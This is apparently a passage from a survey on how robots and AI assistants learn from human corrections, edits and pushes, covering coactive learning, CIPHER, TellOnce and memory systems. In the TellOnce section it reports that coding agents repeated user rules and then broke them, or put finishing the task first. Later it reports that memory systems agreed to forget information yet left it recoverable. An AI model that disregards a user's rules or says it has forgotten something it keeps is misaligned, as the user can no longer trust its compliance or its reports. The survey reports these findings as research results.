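For the traveller, the limit on average loss after T rounds is about 9.5/√T. After three rounds this is 5.5, which is uninformative because she can't lose more than 3 on any single trip. Her actual average loss was 1.7. Guaranteeing an average of 0.1 would take 9,000 rounds, which is more itineraries than anyone will correct.

No other method can guarantee a faster rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with T rounds that each depend on a feature that has not come up before, so earlier corrections are useless and the system can be wrong every time. If the true weights are equal in size and form a vector of length 1, each has size 1/√T, and each mistake gives the user 2/√T less utility than the best choice. Real preferences usually recur, so learning can be much quicker. In a test with simulated film viewers, regret fell substantially after tens of recommendations,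 even when the viewers returned films only moderately better than the ones proposed.

### Do people's corrections meet these conditions?

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour reveals improvements, using data from an earlier study in which 16 students answered questions with Google. For each question, they moved the results the student had clicked on to the top of the first page. According to relevance judgements by five other people, the new order was better in about 60% of cases, worse in about 10% and equally good in the rest. The figures changed little when students had been shown Google's results in reverse order. So clicks can serve as corrections, at least for web searches, where people can quickly tell whether a page answers their question.

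The guarantee also requires the system to have access to every feature that matters. In a test with real relevance ratings, no weighted sum of the available features could match the ratings, and regret levelled off above zero. In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014) hid features from the system in some route-planning tests. Nothing the system could learn would then make all its routes acceptable, so the simulated expert could never stop correcting them.

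They focus mainly on people who can make only small changes, such as swapping two stops on a delivery route. They measure effort by the number of changes, and assume that the person stops when no change would improve the route by at least some minimum amount. With the ordinary update, the average effort per route has an upper limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of routes. If the system instead multiplies each update by the number of changes the person made, the total effort stays within a fixed limit, however many routes the person checks. This version did best in most of the tests but worst in one without hidden features, perhaps because its updates were too large after the first few routes, which needed the most changes.

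Because of the minimum amount, a person who makes no correction may still not have what she wants. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, take the absence of a correction to mean "good enough" and leave the weights unchanged. They trained a simulated car to drive through three houses, with programmed teachers that corrected it only when its choices were bad enough. In two of the houses, the car stopped improving while it still drove noticeably worse than the teacher wanted. Schmittle and colleagues conclude that those teachers were too easily satisfied for the task.

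Finally, coactive learning assumes that the true weights stay the same. The update never discounts old corrections. If the traveller stops minding the airport, its weight will stay at −1 until avoiding it causes problems that she bothers to correct.

In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) applied the method to two real robots that did household chores and handled groceries at a checkout. People could watch several planned movements on a screen and pick one better than the robot's first choice. If all of them were bad, they could change a point along the path, either on the screen or by moving the robot's arm. For instance, someone might move a knife's path further from a vase of flowers. The corrections only had to be improvements on average. Because people saw the plan in a simulator first, they could correct a dangerous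 movement before the robot made it.

### Learning from a push

A robot that works near people may have to learn while it is moving. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about what they want. Robots usually treat a push as a disturbance instead, giving way and then returning to their original path when the person lets go.

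Suppose a robot carries a mug of coffee too high above a table, and someone pushes its arm down. In principle, the robot could use the noisy-choice rule to work out which weights would make that push likely, but this takes too long to calculate during the movement. Losey and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping the start and end fixed. It treats the result as the path the person intended.
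2. It adds up each feature along both paths, such as how close the mug is to the table.
3. It changes each weight in proportion to the difference, which is the coactive update with a smaller step.
4. It plans the rest of the movement again with the new weights.

Because of the last step, if someone pushes the arm away from one obstacle, the robot will also keep further away from the next one. In a simulation, a robot that learned this way needed fewer corrections to avoid a laptop than one that only bent its path.

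Losey and colleagues then asked ten people to correct a real robot arm on three tasks, such as keeping a cup upright. When the robot learned from their pushes, people used less force and spent less time correcting it than when it returned to its original path. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 when it learned and 1.7 when it didn't. They did not find it any more predictable when it learned, and one participant said it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard push.

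The researchers had told participants what the robot should do, so everyone had a clear and steady goal. The method assumes such a goal, at least for the duration of a task. It also assumes that every push is deliberate and improves the path, so the robot will learn from accidental bumps too.

### One push, several features

People find it hard to change only one feature of a robot arm's movement when they push it. Suppose the person who pushes the mug down also tilts it slightly and pulls it towards herself. On a scale from 0 to 1, closeness to the table rises by 0.4, closeness to her by 0.2 and the tilt by 0.1. If the robot updates the weights for all three features, it will start to favour tilted mugs and movements close to people, and she will have to undo this with more pushes.

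Losey and colleagues suggest updating only the feature that changed the most, in this case closeness to the table. They tested this on a simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards herself by accident. She had to correct the robot during 3.6 time steps on average, compared with 5.2 when it updated every feature. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two methods did equally well.

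The results with 12 real people were mixed. When the robot held a cup at the wrong angle and also too high, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, this method was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at correcting the height. This may be because some pushes changed the angle more than the height, so the robot ignored the height change that the person intended. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants thought it was better at learning what they intended. But their corrections did not take significantly less time or force.

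A second push may also show what the person meant by the first. If someone pushes the mug down and then straightens it, she probably did not mean to tilt it with the first push. *Physical Interaction as Communication* treats each push as separate evidence, but *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) accounts for how successive pushes are related.

Ngui and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by having the person change the surroundings instead. The robot repeats the same movement in a virtual scene while she moves objects until she finds the movement acceptable. Only the objects have moved, so they must be why she now accepts it. In one test, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop that stood next to a cup. When it learned from changes to its own path, it avoided the places where the laptop and the cup had stood. When it learned from scenes in which the laptop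 had moved, one of the four models they tried learned roughly the right rule. The researchers made all these corrections themselves, so we don't yet know whether other people would find this natural.

None of this helps if the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. Losey and colleagues gave their robot only two or three features, all of them relevant and easy to understand. Without a feature for laptops, the robot would have attributed a push away from one to whatever else had changed, such as the height of the arm. Ngui and colleagues build on an earlier method that lets people teach a missing feature. The person guides the arm several times from a place where the problem is severe, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it disappears. But she first has to realise that the robot lacks the feature.

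### When a person steps in

A robot can also learn from when someone interrupts it. If a person watches it carry a mug for five seconds and stops it as it nears a laptop, she was probably happier with the first few seconds than with the last one. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects.

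Each correction yielded two sets of comparisons. The first is based on the assumption that the person preferred her corrected movement to what the robot was about to do. The second is based on the assumption that she thought the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until she stepped in, so she preferred each moment before then to the one that followed. A neural network learned from each set to score the robot's behaviour.

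Wang and Fitzgerald could not observe what people truly valued, so they tested the scores on two other tasks. The first was to infer the location the robot was supposed to reach. The network did this slightly better when it had learned from the corrected movements than from timing alone. The second task was to predict how soon the person would step in, and here timing was clearly better. In preliminary tests, the predictions were off by an average of about 0.9 seconds when the network had learned from timing, and 1.2 seconds when it had learned from the corrected movements. Using both gave results close to the best on each task, including for people whose corrections the network had never seen.

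Predicting an interruption could be useful in itself, because the robot could then slow down or ask. But Wang and Fitzgerald did not let a robot act on the scores, so they have not shown that learning from timing reduces the need for later corrections. The method also depends on people reacting promptly. If the robot swings too close to the laptop and is already moving away by the time someone stops it, the comparisons will count the recovery as the worst part.

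## How do AI assistants learn from edits and corrections?

A robot that learns from a push only has to change the weights of two or three features, but an AI assistant that drafts emails or writes code has no such short list of features to adjust. If a traveller changes "Dear Sir or Madam" to "Hi" in a message to her hotel, the assistant has to work out what preference the edit reflects, store it, and decide when to apply it.

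### Where to keep the lesson

Developers can have the assistant write what it learns from a correction into its *prompt*, the text the model reads before each task. They can also keep a library of rules, or a memory of past conversations that the assistant searches. Or they can train the model, which changes its weights (here, the billions of numbers inside a neural network, not the weights of features). The method determines when the lesson applies and how easily the user can inspect or undo it.

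| Place | When the lesson applies | Can the user read it? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | In every task, unless the wording limits it | Yes | Edit or delete the sentence |
| Rule library | In tasks that fit the rule's stated scope | Yes, including the scope | Change or withdraw the rule |
| Searchable memory | Whenever the search happens to find it | Yes, but it is hard to predict which entries will turn up | Delete every copy |
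| Model weights | Potentially in any task, for everyone who uses the model | No | Retrain the model or go back to an earlier version |

Users seem to want the control that written lessons allow. For *Designing with Cinematic Language*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who make videos with AI. Several wanted the tool to learn the choices they kept making, such as how they film dialogue. But participants also wanted to see what the tool had learned, change or reject it, and decide where it applied.

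A searchable memory may not help much even if it contains the right lesson. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on four simulated users with preferences about 14 aspects of an assistant's behaviour, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before acting. After 99 sessions with a user, the assistant had to choose the right behaviour in new tasks. It did so 49.6% of the time with no memory, about 50% with each of three searchable memories, and 59.2% with a single file of notes that it read in full. Random guessing would have scored 45.2%.

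The searches mostly returned irrelevant text. Li and colleagues checked what the assistant could see just before it chose, and that text included a relevant preference in 60 of 111 cases with the file but only 7 of 334 with the searchable memories. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent unprompted. All the memories contained the objection, but one search returned the reminder without it. The searches probably missed preferences because they looked for text similar to the current request, and a complaint about the assistant's behavior may have little in common with the next task.

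### From an edit to a written preference

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed that an assistant should describe the preference behind each edit in words and reuse the description later. They call this framework PRELUDE. It leaves the model's weights alone, because training a separate model for each of millions of users would be expensive and could undo safety properties that developers had tested. Their method, CIPHER, has four steps:

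1. The assistant finds the past tasks most similar to the new one (five, in the version described here).
2. It merges the preferences it inferred in those tasks into one description, such as "informal, short, no closing", and adds this to the prompt.
3. It writes a draft, and the user edits it.
4. If the user changed very little, the assistant stores the description it used. Otherwise, it asks a language model which preference would best explain the edit, and stores the answer.

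Gao and colleagues measure the user's effort by *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the edited version. Changing "Best regards, Anna" to "Cheers, Anna" takes one substitution and one deletion, so the distance is 2 when counted in words. Gao and colleagues count in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

GPT-4 simulated a user who edited 200 summaries and 200 emails. The simulated user's preferences depended on the document's source, which the assistant did not know. For example, the user wanted news stories retold for young children and Wikipedia pages reduced to bullet points.

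| What the assistant did | Total edit distance, summaries | Total edit distance, emails |
|---|---|---|
| Learned nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Inferred one preference for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Looked at similar past edits without describing them | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| Used CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Knew the true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 32% for summaries and 68% for emails, but text from an assistant that knew the true preferences needed far less editing. Inferring a single preference for all documents made the summaries worse than learning nothing, probably because a style that suited one kind of document was wrong for the others.

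The fourth step treats a lack of edits as approval. If a busy user sends a poor draft unchanged, CIPHER stores its wrong guess and may reuse it in similar tasks. The experiment could not reveal this problem, because the simulated user was supposed to edit every draft that did not meet its preferences. Edit distance is also a rough measure of effort. Deleting a long paragraph takes a second but counts as hundreds of edits, while correcting a date may count as a single edit even if it took ten minutes of checking.

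Gao and colleagues also ran two small tests with people. Seven people compared CIPHER's summaries with those of the assistant that looked at past edits directly, and the majority preferred CIPHER's in 11 of 15 pairs. Three others edited summaries to fit preferences the researchers gave them, rather than for their own use. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those by an assistant that was given the preferences.

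### Three ways to train on the same edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, used edits to change the model's weights. Suppose an assistant receives a request x and writes a draft y, which the user turns into y′. This gives developers three kinds of training data:

- The edited version is a *target text*. Developers can train the assistant to make it more likely, by increasing log π(y′ | x), where π(y′ | x) is the probability that the assistant writes y′.
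- The edit is a *comparison*, since the user presumably prefers y′ to y. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss as a reward model, but the score of a text is β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π₀ is the assistant before training and β is a constant.
- The edit distance is a *cost*, or a negative reward. Developers can train a second model to predict how much the user would edit any draft, and then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant write drafts with a low predicted cost.

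The theory suggests that the best choice depends on how thoroughly people edit. Let γ be the smallest chance that a user turns a draft directly into the best possible version. Misra and colleagues prove that after editing, the distance between the text and what the assistant would ideally write is at most 1 − γ times its original size. If γ is 0.9, at most 10% of the distance remains, but if γ is 0.2, as much as 80% may remain. An assistant that imitates the edited texts may never close the remaining distance, however many edits it sees.

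Comparisons do not have this limit. As in coactive learning, each edit only has to be an improvement, and with enough edits the remaining gap can become as small as the developers like. The proof assumes that people edit according to a "balance equation":

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x),

where q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that the user changes y into y′, and π* is the ideal assistant. So if the ideal assistant would write "Hi" three times as often as "Dear Sir or Madam", the traveller must be three times as likely to change the formal greeting to the informal one as the reverse. The original drafts must also be varied enough to show which of the possible assistants is better.

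Learning from the edit distance needs the fewest edits when that distance is easy to predict and the original assistant already writes good drafts fairly often. In all three cases, the guarantees require about four times as many edits to halve the remaining error. Under these guarantees, the ideal assistant is one that stays fairly close to the original and whose drafts need little editing, so a mistake that the user never notices doesn't count as a mistake.

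Misra and colleagues tested the first two approaches on Gao's tasks, again with language models as users. "Strong" users corrected everything they disliked in a draft, while "weak" users corrected only some of it each time. They trained assistants on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then had a strong user edit 200 new drafts. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft.

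| Training method | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Target text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparison (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained assistants | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

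As the theory predicts, imitating the edited summaries worked much better when users had corrected everything, and barely helped when they had made only partial corrections. For emails, training on comparisons worked equally well with both kinds of user, but for summaries, it produced worse results than no training when the users were strong. This may be partly because the DPO assistants tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, although the researchers cut off the repetition before measuring.

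Training on target texts and comparisons together gave the best summaries by a wide margin, but it did little for emails when the edits were partial. The last method in the table keeps the three trained assistants and gradually favours whichever one needs the least editing. It was never the best method, but it never did very badly. Misra and colleagues did not test learning from the amount of editing because it was hard to implement.

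Users of chat assistants often reply with a complaint instead of editing the answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on these replies. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they only wanted yes or no. The same model then calculates how likely each token of its answer would have been if it had known about the complaint. If a token's probability falls from 60% to 10%, its training signal is ln(0.10 / 0.60) ≈ −1.8, and training makes that token less likely in similar situations.

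Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved on that test, but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding questions. The training pooled conversations from many people, so the models learned what users in general complain about. To teach models one person's preferences, the researchers used simulated users.

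### Remembering a correction and obeying it

An assistant can have access to the right lesson and still not follow it. Zhou and colleagues, who built TellOnce, call this the *access–compliance gap*. They measured it using one programmer's conversations with coding agents over about two months. From 32 transcripts, each about a million tokens long, they extracted 142 records of the programmer correcting something an agent had done.

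They turned 19 of these records into test tasks, choosing complaints that had come up repeatedly, and removed the preference from each request. The tasks included 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files. The other 123 records supplied the memories and rules. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

| What the agent had | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|
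| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory program | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with a stated scope and a checker | 70.1% |

Agents did no better with only the relevant rules than with all of them, so finding the right rule was not the main difficulty. Some agents acknowledged a rule, or even repeated it in their plan, but then did not follow it. Others treated it as less important than finishing the task. The checker helped, but this comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the more precise rules. The percentages also depend on what this one programmer tended to complain about.

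Li and colleagues found a similar gap when they told models the right preference. The models almost always selected the right setting but did not always follow it. For five of the settings, including short answers and hidden reasoning, only 60% of the replies were satisfactory. One model selected hidden reasoning but then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:".

TellOnce turns corrections into tests. When a programmer complains that a coding agent has left debug files behind again, TellOnce writes a rule about removing them and a test that looks for such files before the agent finishes. It also writes three to nine examples in which the rule is obeyed, broken or irrelevant. A second call to a language model labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. TellOnce uses the test only if these labels and the test's results all match the expected answers.

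In later tasks, TellOnce can block an action, comment on a file the agent produced, or send back a reply for revision. It requests at most three revisions per user message, and the agent can appeal against a judgement by presenting evidence. If there is too little evidence to tell whether the agent obeyed a rule, TellOnce records the result as unknown.

Many rules are impossible to test this way. Zhou and colleagues tried 31 rules. TellOnce correctly declined to write tests for 19 of them because it could not reliably judge them from what it could observe. It produced working tests for 8 of the other 12. Rules without tests still serve as reminders, but the agent may ignore them.

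For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues had three simulated users correct agents on two sets of tasks: planning group trips, and answering questions about a workspace whose files change over time (ClawArena). They then froze what each system had learned and counted how many new questions led to at least one violation of the user's preferences. These are the results for the model GPT-5.6 Sol:

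| What the agent had | Violations, ClawArena | Violations, trip planning |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 100.0% | 56.2% |
| Mem0 | 93.0% | 47.5% |
| PGMem, the best competing system | 81.5% | 15.6% |
| All of TellOnce's rules, as text | 58.7% | 16.9% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 55.5% | 14.1% |
| TellOnce with its checks | 39.2% | 12.6% |

For this model, most of the improvement came from turning corrections into clear rules. The checks helped a lot on ClawArena but little in trip planning, where the agent already followed most written rules. The checks mattered more for a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On ClawArena, they reduced the share of questions on which it broke a rule from 84.7% to 68.8%.

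Obeying the rules did not make the agents noticeably better or worse at the tasks themselves. Zhou and colleagues also tested learning from feedback about how to complete coding tasks, rather than feedback about personal preferences. This raised the quality of GPT-5.6 Sol's first attempts at new tasks only slightly, from 37.0 to 38.6 out of 100. TellOnce uses extra computation for its checks, and the researchers did not give the competing systems the same amount of extra computation.

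### Once, for this project, or always?

A correction rarely comes with instructions about how long it should last. TellOnce looks for clues in the user's own words:

- "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" applies to the current task, so TellOnce stores nothing.
- "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project.
- "From now on, be more detailed" changes a lasting preference, while "be detailed this time" does not.

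TellOnce reads the recent conversation to work out what words such as "this" refer to, but it must support every rule with a quotation from the user. If the scope remains unclear, it does not create a rule.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 192 instructions, made by rewording 24 recurring requests. TellOnce rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task, and held back all 24 that did not make clear when they applied. It accepted 113 of the 120 that should have lasted. But the researchers deliberately made the scope of most instructions clear, and real corrections are often vaguer.

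*Promptile* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users. One participant wrote "make this simple enough for a primary school student". An assistant would need the previous answer to know what "this" was, and still could not tell whether later answers should be equally simple. Participants thought an instruction was worth keeping only if it reliably produced good results. This suggests that an assistant should wait to see whether a correction works before turning it into a rule.

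If an assistant learns a rule that is too narrow, the user has to repeat herself. A rule that is too broad spoils tasks that would otherwise have gone well. Li and colleagues describe a simulated user who wanted to handle one thing at a time in private life but preferred related topics grouped together at work. The assistant's notes recorded the first preference as a general rule, and most of the models then followed it at work too.

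When a user's preferences at work and in private life differed, assistants with a file of notes got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for assistants with no memory. The same notes improved the assistants' choices overall, so the overall average did not show this harm.

TellOnce's cautious design makes sense because a user who has to repeat a correction at least knows what went wrong, but if an old rule spoils a new task, she may not realise that her own correction caused it. CineAssist, the video tool that He and colleagues built after their interviews, takes different precautions. It looks for choices that recur across similar tasks and asks the user to confirm a learned preference before applying it again.

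Choosing the right rules also gets harder as they accumulate. With 47 rules in its library, TellOnce found 93.3% of those that applied to a task, and 84.8% of the rules it selected were relevant. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 80.0% and 70.2%.

### Changing or deleting a lesson

People change their minds, so a system also has to recognise when a new correction replaces an old one. Zhou and colleagues gave TellOnce 16 real corrections from three users, along with the existing rules. TellOnce chose the right kind of update in 15 cases, but in two of those it picked the wrong rule to change, usually because several rules were similar.

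An assistant may recognise a user's newer preference but still be influenced by the old one. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how memories mislead AI agents, gives the example of a user who asks for resources on Indian classical music. The agent recommends suitable ones but connects them to the user's old interest in Pacific Island rhythms.

Deleting a memory is even harder. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems, running on several language models, with 135 requests to forget something, such as a home address or an old habit. To pass, a system had to have stored the information, remove it so thoroughly that trick questions could not recover it, and keep everything else. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%).

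The systems either left the information recoverable or deleted far too much. One reason is that some of them store the same fact in several places, such as the original conversation, a list of extracted facts and a summary. The standard is stricter than most corrections require, because a traveller who no longer wants informal emails does not need her assistant to conceal that old preference under close questioning. But the results suggest that users should not assume an assistant has forgotten something just because it agreed to.

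### How realistic are the simulated users?

Language models played the users in most of these experiments, working from a written list of preferences that changed only when the researchers changed it. Real people may discover a preference halfway through an edit, change their standards as they go, or let a mistake pass because they are tired. The experiments therefore mostly show how well an assistant can recover a fixed list from consistent corrections.

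Zhou and colleagues compared their simulator with real people, using 790 moments from five AI researchers' conversations with AI systems. In 357 of these moments, the researcher had corrected the system. The simulator objected in 95% of those cases and stayed silent in 94% of the others. It was much less accurate at predicting why people objected, identifying the preference behind the researcher's correction only 67% of the time.

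Corrections were also probably far more common in the sample than in ordinary use. If a person corrected an assistant at only 5 of every 100 moments, a simulator with the same error rates would object at about ten, and at more than half of those the real person would have said nothing. An assistant that learned from these objections would pick up rules nobody had asked for.

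## Does a correction say more than an answer to a question?

When a traveller picks one of two itineraries, her assistant learns which of the two she prefers. It should be able to learn more when she edits an itinerary, because she chooses that edit over every other change she could have made. How much more depends on how carefully she edits and whether the assistant knows which changes she considered.

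### Feedback as a choice

To apply the noisy-choice rule to a kind of feedback, Jeon and colleagues work out which options the person had and what behaviour each option stands for. For example, someone watching a robot can switch it off or do nothing. Switching it off stands for the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing stands for whatever the robot was about to do. If she switches it off, she probably prefers the robot staying still to what it was about to do.

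| What the person does | What she chose from | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two trips | The two trips | The trip she picked |
| Makes a correction (bold reading) | Every correction she could have made | The corrected version |
| Makes a correction (cautious reading) | The original and her corrected version | The corrected version |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The robot staying where it is |
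| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she might have given | Any behaviour that fits the instruction |

The meaning of a person's choice can depend on the options she did not take. A robot that never moves would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so.

### How many bits?

A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, because the information gain can't exceed the entropy of the choice, which is at most log₂ n, reached when all the options are equally likely. So a choice between two options carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among eight at most 3.

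Suppose the assistant proposes a trip, and the traveller can keep or change the connecting airport, the departure time and the seat. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible versions, including the original. If the assistant considers each equally likely to be her favourite, and she edits the trip into her favourite, her edit gives the assistant 3 bits of information. If the assistant instead asks her to compare two versions that differ only in the airport, her answer reveals only which airport she prefers, which is 1 bit. She would have to answer three such questions to convey as much as one edit.

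Mistakes reduce both figures. Suppose the right airport, time or seat is worth 2 more units of utility than the wrong one, and β = 1. She then gets each right 88% of the time, so a comparison carries 0.47 bits and an edit carries three times as much, 1.42 bits. But this assumes she is as careful about each part of the edit as she would be about a single question. If she gets each part right only 70% of the time, because she has more to think about, the edit carries 0.36 bits, less than the comparison. The edit is more informative only if she gets each part right more than about 73% of the time.

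She may also fix only the worst fault to save effort. Suppose she cares most about the airport, then the departure time, then the seat, and never changes more than one of them. Her edit then carries 1.75 bits, but only if the assistant knows she works this way. If it assumes she fixed everything she disliked, it will conclude that she was happy with the departure time when she had merely stopped editing. Jeon and colleagues note that a system can allow for this by counting the person's effort against each option.

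Real corrections can be very noisy. *Q-OIL* (2026) asked eight people familiar with controlling robots to supervise a simulated one and step in when it was failing or making too little progress. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, judged by a reference score for each task. If both actions were equally likely to be better beforehand, such a correction gives between 0.001 and 0.12 bits of information about which one was better. A few clumsy moves may still rescue a stuck robot, so these figures probably understate how useful the interventions were as a whole. But they suggest that a system should not assume each correction is the best one possible.

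### Options the person never considered

The bold reading can also mislead a system when the person chooses carefully but doesn't know about all the options. Suppose the assistant proposes a trip that arrives late, and the traveller replaces it with a punctual one through the airport she dislikes. A third trip is punctual and avoids that airport, but she didn't scroll far enough to see it. The assistant initially assigns a 50% chance to her minding the airport. It uses the same weights as before (2 for arriving on time, and −1 or 0 for the airport) and assumes that she chooses reliably, with β = 5.

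If the assistant knows that she saw only two trips, the probability that she minds stays at almost exactly 50%, since she would have picked the punctual trip whether or not she minded. If it assumes that she saw all three, the probability falls to about 1%, because someone who minded would almost certainly have taken the third trip. The assistant then becomes nearly certain that she doesn't mind, which is false, and a higher β would make it even more certain.

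*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some such errors do much more harm than others. In the most extreme case, the system infers that the person made the worst choice available, and learns the opposite of what she wants. The paper therefore suggests that designers who are unsure about the options should lean towards the less harmful errors.

The cautious reading avoids the traveller's problem, because she certainly knew about both the original trip and her replacement. But it treats her correction as a choice between those two options, so the correction can give at most 1 bit of information, the same as a comparison.

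### What corrections never compare

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, asked what a system would still not know about a person's utility function if she gave it every possible piece of feedback of one kind, without mistakes. They proved that a full set of comparisons leaves less ambiguity than a full set of corrections. A correction replaces the system's behaviour with something else it could have done from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can involve any two outcomes.

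Suppose the traveller can fly from her home town or from a city an hour away by train. Her weights are 2 for arriving on time and −1.5 for the train journey. Once the assistant has proposed a trip, she can only swap it for another from the same airport.

| Trip | Arrives on time | Needs the train | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| From home, punctual | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| From the city, punctual | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
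| From home, late | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From the city, late | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |

Her corrections can show only that she prefers to arrive on time. The train journey is the same before and after every correction, so the assistant cannot tell whether she likes or dislikes the train. Comparisons between the airports show that she dislikes it but would rather take it than arrive late. If the two weights are plotted as an arrow on a graph, only the arrow's direction matters, because doubling both weights would not change her ranking. Corrections leave half of all directions possible, and comparisons leave only an eighth.

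The general proof first shows that any weights that fit all the comparisons must also fit all the corrections, because each correction is also a comparison between two outcomes with the same starting point. To show that the comparisons rule out more weights, Larian and colleagues take two outcomes with different starting points whose order the corrections do not determine. Some weights fit every correction but put these two outcomes in the wrong order, and a direct comparison rules out those weights. The proof relies heavily on the mild assumption that such a pair exists, which requires at least two starting points.

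The theorem is compatible with the bit count because the bit count measures how much one act of feedback can convey, while the theorem concerns which preferences a kind of feedback can ever reveal. The assistant may learn about the airport, the time and the seat from a single edit, but it will not learn about the train from any number of edits.

A small test by Larian and colleagues seems harder to reconcile with the bit count. They gave a simulated learner between one and 20 random pieces of feedback about a grid world with two features. Comparisons left less ambiguity than corrections at every amount of feedback, although the bit count suggests that each correction should carry more information. This happened because they used the cautious reading, so each correction ruled out no more than a comparison could, and later corrections often repeated what earlier ones had shown. Demonstrations,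 in which a person shows the best behaviour and so rejects all the alternatives, left the least ambiguity throughout. Corrections would presumably have done better under the bold reading, which, like a demonstration, treats the person's choice as the best of many.

The advantage of comparisons may be smaller in practice. Developers of chat assistants usually ask annotators to compare two answers to the same request, so these comparisons share a starting point too. A robot also cannot choose where it starts, so knowing how a person ranks outcomes from different starting points would not change what it does while its surroundings stay the same. That knowledge matters when circumstances change, for example if the assistant later has to choose the airport itself.

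Varied experience can supply some of that knowledge. Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback of every kind in one environment can leave ambiguities in a utility function that matter in other environments. They then tested a method that picks the most informative environments and feedback from 40 grid worlds. The learner made no serious mistakes in ten new worlds, whether it learned from corrections or from comparisons. However, the simulated teacher knew the true utility function and never made an error.

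### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran a broader comparison on ten simulated tasks. In six, a virtual body had to walk, run or swim, while three involved driving and one a robot arm. For each task, they generated 10,000 items of each kind of feedback, mostly about stretches of behaviour up to 50 steps long. They fitted a reward model to each kind and used it to train an agent.

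| Kind of feedback | How the simulation produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the true total reward |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches of behaviour, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | A good attempt by an expert program |
| Correction | An expert program's attempt from the same starting point, if it beat the original |
| Description | The average true reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
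| Comparison of descriptions | The better of two such groups |

When the feedback contained no errors, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did best at swimming. Metz and colleagues also found that in the walking, running and swimming tasks, the scores of reward models trained on corrections and demonstrations followed the true rewards least closely. But a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its agent performed. In the task with a humanoid body, some agents performed almost as well as the experts even though their reward models were inaccurate.

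Metz and colleagues then added errors of comparable size to each kind of feedback. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, which narrowed their lead over those trained on demonstrations. Models trained on descriptions lost the least. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially those trained on corrections, even though it made the reward models less accurate. They suspect that noise keeps a model from learning too strong a preference between two options that are almost equally good.

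This is weak evidence against corrections by real people. The corrections came from imperfect expert programs, while the ratings, comparisons and descriptions came directly from the true rewards. The reward model also used the cautious reading, so it learned only that the expert's attempt was better than the original. The most successful kind of feedback would be very hard to collect, since few people could assign a number to each of 10,000 types of situation. And the model received equal numbers of each kind of feedback, even though some kinds take people much longer to provide than others.

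### Borderline decisions reveal the most

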